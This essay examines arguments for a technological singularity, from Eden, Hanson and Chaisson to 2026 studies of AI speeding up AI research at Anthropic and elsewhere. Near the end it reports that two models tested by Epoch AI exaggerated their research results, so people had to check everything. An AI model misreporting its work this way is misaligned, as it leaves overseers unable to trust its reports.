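After almost a decade of studying the subject, Eden concluded that every careful account of a technological singularity in this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth in some quantity, such as economic output or computing power per dollar. A discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which might take a few hours or several decades. Superintelligence means minds too far above the human level for IQ scores to be meaningful.

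Acceleration, a break in history and superhuman intelligence can each occur without the other two. World population grew by more people each year for most of the twentieth century, without a break or a superhuman mind. The Aztecs suffered a complete break in 1521, when Spain and its local allies destroyed their capital, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a curve drawn from Aztec history. If somebody built a superhuman machine that was too slow and expensive to use, superintelligence would exist and history would go on much as before.

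Writers have also combined the three claims in different ways. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

| Writer | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (1909) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ogburn (1922) | Yes | No | No |
| Good (1965) | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge (1993) | Yes, mainly to set the date | Yes | Yes |
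| Chaisson (2013) | Yes | No | Yes |

Eden lists beliefs that often go together, but he doesn't connect them. He writes that an upward curve, projected into the future, "is said to be leading to a discontinuity", but he doesn't defend this inference. His remark about IQ doesn't support it either, because a mind can be too clever for the test to measure without there being a break in history.

### An infinite value

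The most direct argument from acceleration to a break uses a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date. The argument also assumes, first, that the formula holds almost until that date and, second, that the infinity corresponds to some event in the world. Von Foerster and his colleagues supported the first assumption in 1960 by proposing that larger populations cooperate better. Later writers have disagreed about the second.

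According to Bellina and colleagues, some writers take the infinity to mean that growth must slow down before the date, because nothing real becomes infinite. Others think a new stage of history is approaching, a view common in "Big History", a field that treats the human past as the latest part of the history of the universe. Bellina and colleagues also quote Koppl and his co-authors, who say a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether". The infinity is not much evidence for either a slowdown or a new stage if it can support both.

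Bellina and colleagues object that their growth equations contain nothing that limits growth, so the end date cannot show when a limit will take effect. Growth in separate steps never reaches infinity, but it can still become too fast for anything real to follow. In their fastest-growing equation, every combination of existing elements, however large, has the same small chance of producing a new one. Suppose a stock of 10 elements produces one new element in the first step. In continuous time, the stock becomes infinite in less than one and a half steps. In separate steps, it grows from 10 to 11, 13, 21 and 2,069, and the next value has 620 digits.

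Growth by combination can continue without an end date, as American patents show. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of technological codes, which are labels for the technologies in an invention. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, while the number of codes grew linearly until 1980. In their model, inventors combine codes to make patents, but patents do not create new codes. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, but patents grow only exponentially because new codes are added at a steady rate. Combination can lead to an end date only if its products can themselves be combined.

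### A human limit

A break could also follow from acceleration by way of Toffler's threshold, the point at which change becomes too fast for people to cope. This requires the additional premise that people's ability to cope has a limit that does not rise with the pace of change. In 1955, von Neumann had pointed to a different limit, the size of the Earth.

Even a fixed limit on how fast people can adapt would not produce a break in history as long as people made all the changes. Engineers who cannot keep up with new tools invent more slowly, and customers who are tired of new products stop buying them. Overload would therefore slow change until its pace settled near the fastest that people could manage.

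The overload can keep growing only if something drives change whether or not people can cope. Competition might do this, since an army may have to adopt a weapon because its enemy has, even if neither side understands the consequences. Machines that invent without people would do it more thoroughly. For history to break, people's ability to cope would also have to collapse suddenly when they passed the limit. If the strain increased gradually, historians would find a long decline in how well people coped, with no single date for the break.

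### A horizon of prediction

Acceleration might cause a break in a third way, by bringing closer a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events. Eden traces this sense of "singularity" to black holes. Whether the horizon gets closer depends on the curve. Suppose people can foresee events until some measure of the world has doubled. On an exponential that doubles every 20 years, they can always see 20 years ahead, so they never reach the horizon. On the hyperbola that ends at year 40, they can see 20 years ahead at the start, ten at year 20 and two and a half at year 35.

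So the distance people can see into the future shrinks only if growth is faster than exponential, which brings back the difficulties with infinite values, or if something other than speed makes the future hard to predict. Vinge offered a reason of the second kind when he argued that people would be unable to understand minds greater than their own.

A horizon also depends on the observer. According to physicists, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its event horizon. Eden distinguishes a singularity of superintelligent machines from one in which people greatly improve their own minds, and the black hole is a poor comparison for the second kind if everyone takes part. Only people who stayed as they were would become unable to follow what was happening. Those who improved themselves step by step could understand each change as it came,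 and might look back on the transition as a few busy decades.

### A new cause

Good, Solomonoff and Vinge took a fourth route, arguing that history would break when machines took over the work of invention. Their argument holds only if machines can do this work and each improvement in the machines speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. Good took the second condition for granted, and Solomonoff quantified it.

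This is the most plausible of the four routes because it includes an account of what would be different after the break. But it hardly starts from acceleration, since the new cause comes first and the acceleration follows.

A new cause need not make the break unique, since farming and steam power were also new causes of growth. Chaisson and the economist Robin Hanson both accept that change has accelerated, but they see the next transformation as one more in a series.

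### Chaisson's flow of energy

Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system each second divided by the system's mass. His values in *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) are about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 2 for animals, 15 for the human brain and 50 for modern society. For society, he divides the energy people use by their combined body mass. The Sun gives off far more energy than a person, but very little per kilogram because its mass is so large. Systems that appeared later generally have higher values.

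Eden calls Chaisson's argument a powerful counterargument to the singularity, because it applies one physical quantity to galaxies, living things and aeroplanes. Chaisson expects something to surpass human beings but sees no reason to consider that step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". His numbers fit this view, since energy flow per kilogram rose more than twentyfold from plants to animals and only about threefold from brains to society.

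As a measure of complexity, however, energy rate density gives odd results. A kettle that weighs two kilograms when full and draws 2,000 watts scores 1,000, nearly 70 times as much as a human brain. Chaisson's ranking looks more sensible for broad classes of system, but we could not use it to determine whether a particular machine had overtaken people. Such a machine might even use less energy per kilogram than a brain does.

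Vinge could also accept everything Chaisson says about the universe. He claimed only that the regular patterns of human affairs would end, and a step that is ordinary on the scale of galaxies can still end them. The appearance of humans was one more step in a series billions of years long, but it was also a disaster for the mammoths. Eden quotes Sandberg's remark that "a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" put people far ahead of the other apes. Chaisson's argument works only against people who think the coming change will be unique in the history of the universe.

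### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's challenge is more direct because he measures human history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three exponential modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The doubling time stays constant within each mode, and nearly all the acceleration comes from the changes between modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Times faster than the mode before |
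|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |
| Next mode, if it speeds up by a similar factor | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 |

Both changes were abrupt compared with the growth that preceded them. Farming spread over several thousand years, after a period in which output doubled every 224,000 years, and industry took over in about two centuries, after a period in which output doubled every 909 years. Hanson found that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each mode of growth. He cautioned that the evidence was weak, but concluded that a new mode might appear within the next century and that its doubling time would be measured in days.

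In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that the most likely cause of a sharp break in the growth rate would be machines able to replace human workers, because factories can make machines much faster than parents can raise children. Machines only as capable as people would be enough if they were cheap to copy. Hanson also used ordinary economics to work out what would happen to wages and investment afterwards. He therefore accepts such a break but does not think it would prevent prediction.

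The forecast depends on only two earlier changes of mode, and its doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is an extrapolation, since world output has never doubled that fast. Hanson explained the slower growth by treating the present economy as a mixture of farming and industry. In that case growth should have kept climbing towards 11 per cent a year, but on Maddison's figures it peaked at less than half that rate and then fell. In 2008 Hanson used a doubling time of 15 years for the industrial economy. With that figure, the same method gives the next mode a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

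The timing of the change is just as hard to predict. In the two earlier cases, a mode ended after output had grown, loosely speaking, a few hundredfold. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so it would reach that level after another one or two doublings, or about 25 to 50 years at 3 per cent a year. But two cases are little to base a forecast on, and nothing in the fit explains why a mode should end after that much growth.

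If the pattern kept repeating, it would also produce an end date. If output doubled every two weeks, eight doublings, enough to multiply it by 256, would take about four months. If the following mode were 200 times faster, its eight doublings would take about 13 hours. If the speed-ups continued at this rate, the lengths of all the later modes would have a finite sum, like the intervals between Hawkins's mindsteps. A series of exponential modes avoids a final date only if the speed-ups shrink or the series stops, and three modes are too few to show whether either will happen.

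### Machines helping to build machines in 2026

Researchers can test Vinge's mechanism without data from past centuries, because AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the difference.

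*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks on company data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might have helped competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

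Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the methods used. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier progress. If computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

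The company may have given its researchers more computers as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers work faster, a company has a strong incentive to expand the computing power for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Tripling that progress takes more than seven times the labour with the same computers, but only three times the labour if research computing triples too. Tadepalli estimates that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The feedback would then depend partly on how fast the company can buy chips, much as it depends on yearly spending in Solomonoff's equations.

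Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback could keep accelerating without extra computing power. That would require better models to supply more research labour, that labour to increase the total research effort, and that effort to produce better models. He takes the Anthropic data as strong evidence that better models supply more labour, but much weaker evidence that labour alone is enough, because a shortage of computers for experiments might still cap progress at several times today's pace. He now finds an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way".

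One doubling of the pace cannot settle whether a break in history follows, because it fits several curves. Davidson estimates that Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of ordinary progress during the speed-up. Suppose that much progress was enough to double the pace.

- If every further doubling takes another two years' worth of progress, the next three come after one year, then six months, then three months. All the later doublings fit into two years.
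- If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the one before, a doubling arrives every two years and there is no end date.
- If the pace never doubles again, progress simply continues at the new rate, as in one of Hanson's modes.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only "if acceleration compounds", an extra premise that Good left out.

Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company has also been releasing models faster, but this does not by itself show faster progress, because each release may be a smaller step.

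*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could do a whole research project alone. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, or 35 per cent on a generous assessment. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also exaggerated their results, so people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably been trained on the original paper still did not match its method.

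These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because AI can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it. Vinge's break requires more than a speedup, since he expected the creative impetus to stop coming from people. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, so the gap may not last long.

Such studies are relevant to the feedback because they measure how much research the machines do and how much faster the next machines improve as a result. They cannot confirm a law covering all of history, because it would also have to hold for centuries when no machine helped to design another. Whether Anthropic's pace doubles again next year or falls back, the coal figures for 1840 to 1900 stay the same, and Adams still had no reason to take the square root of 300 years.
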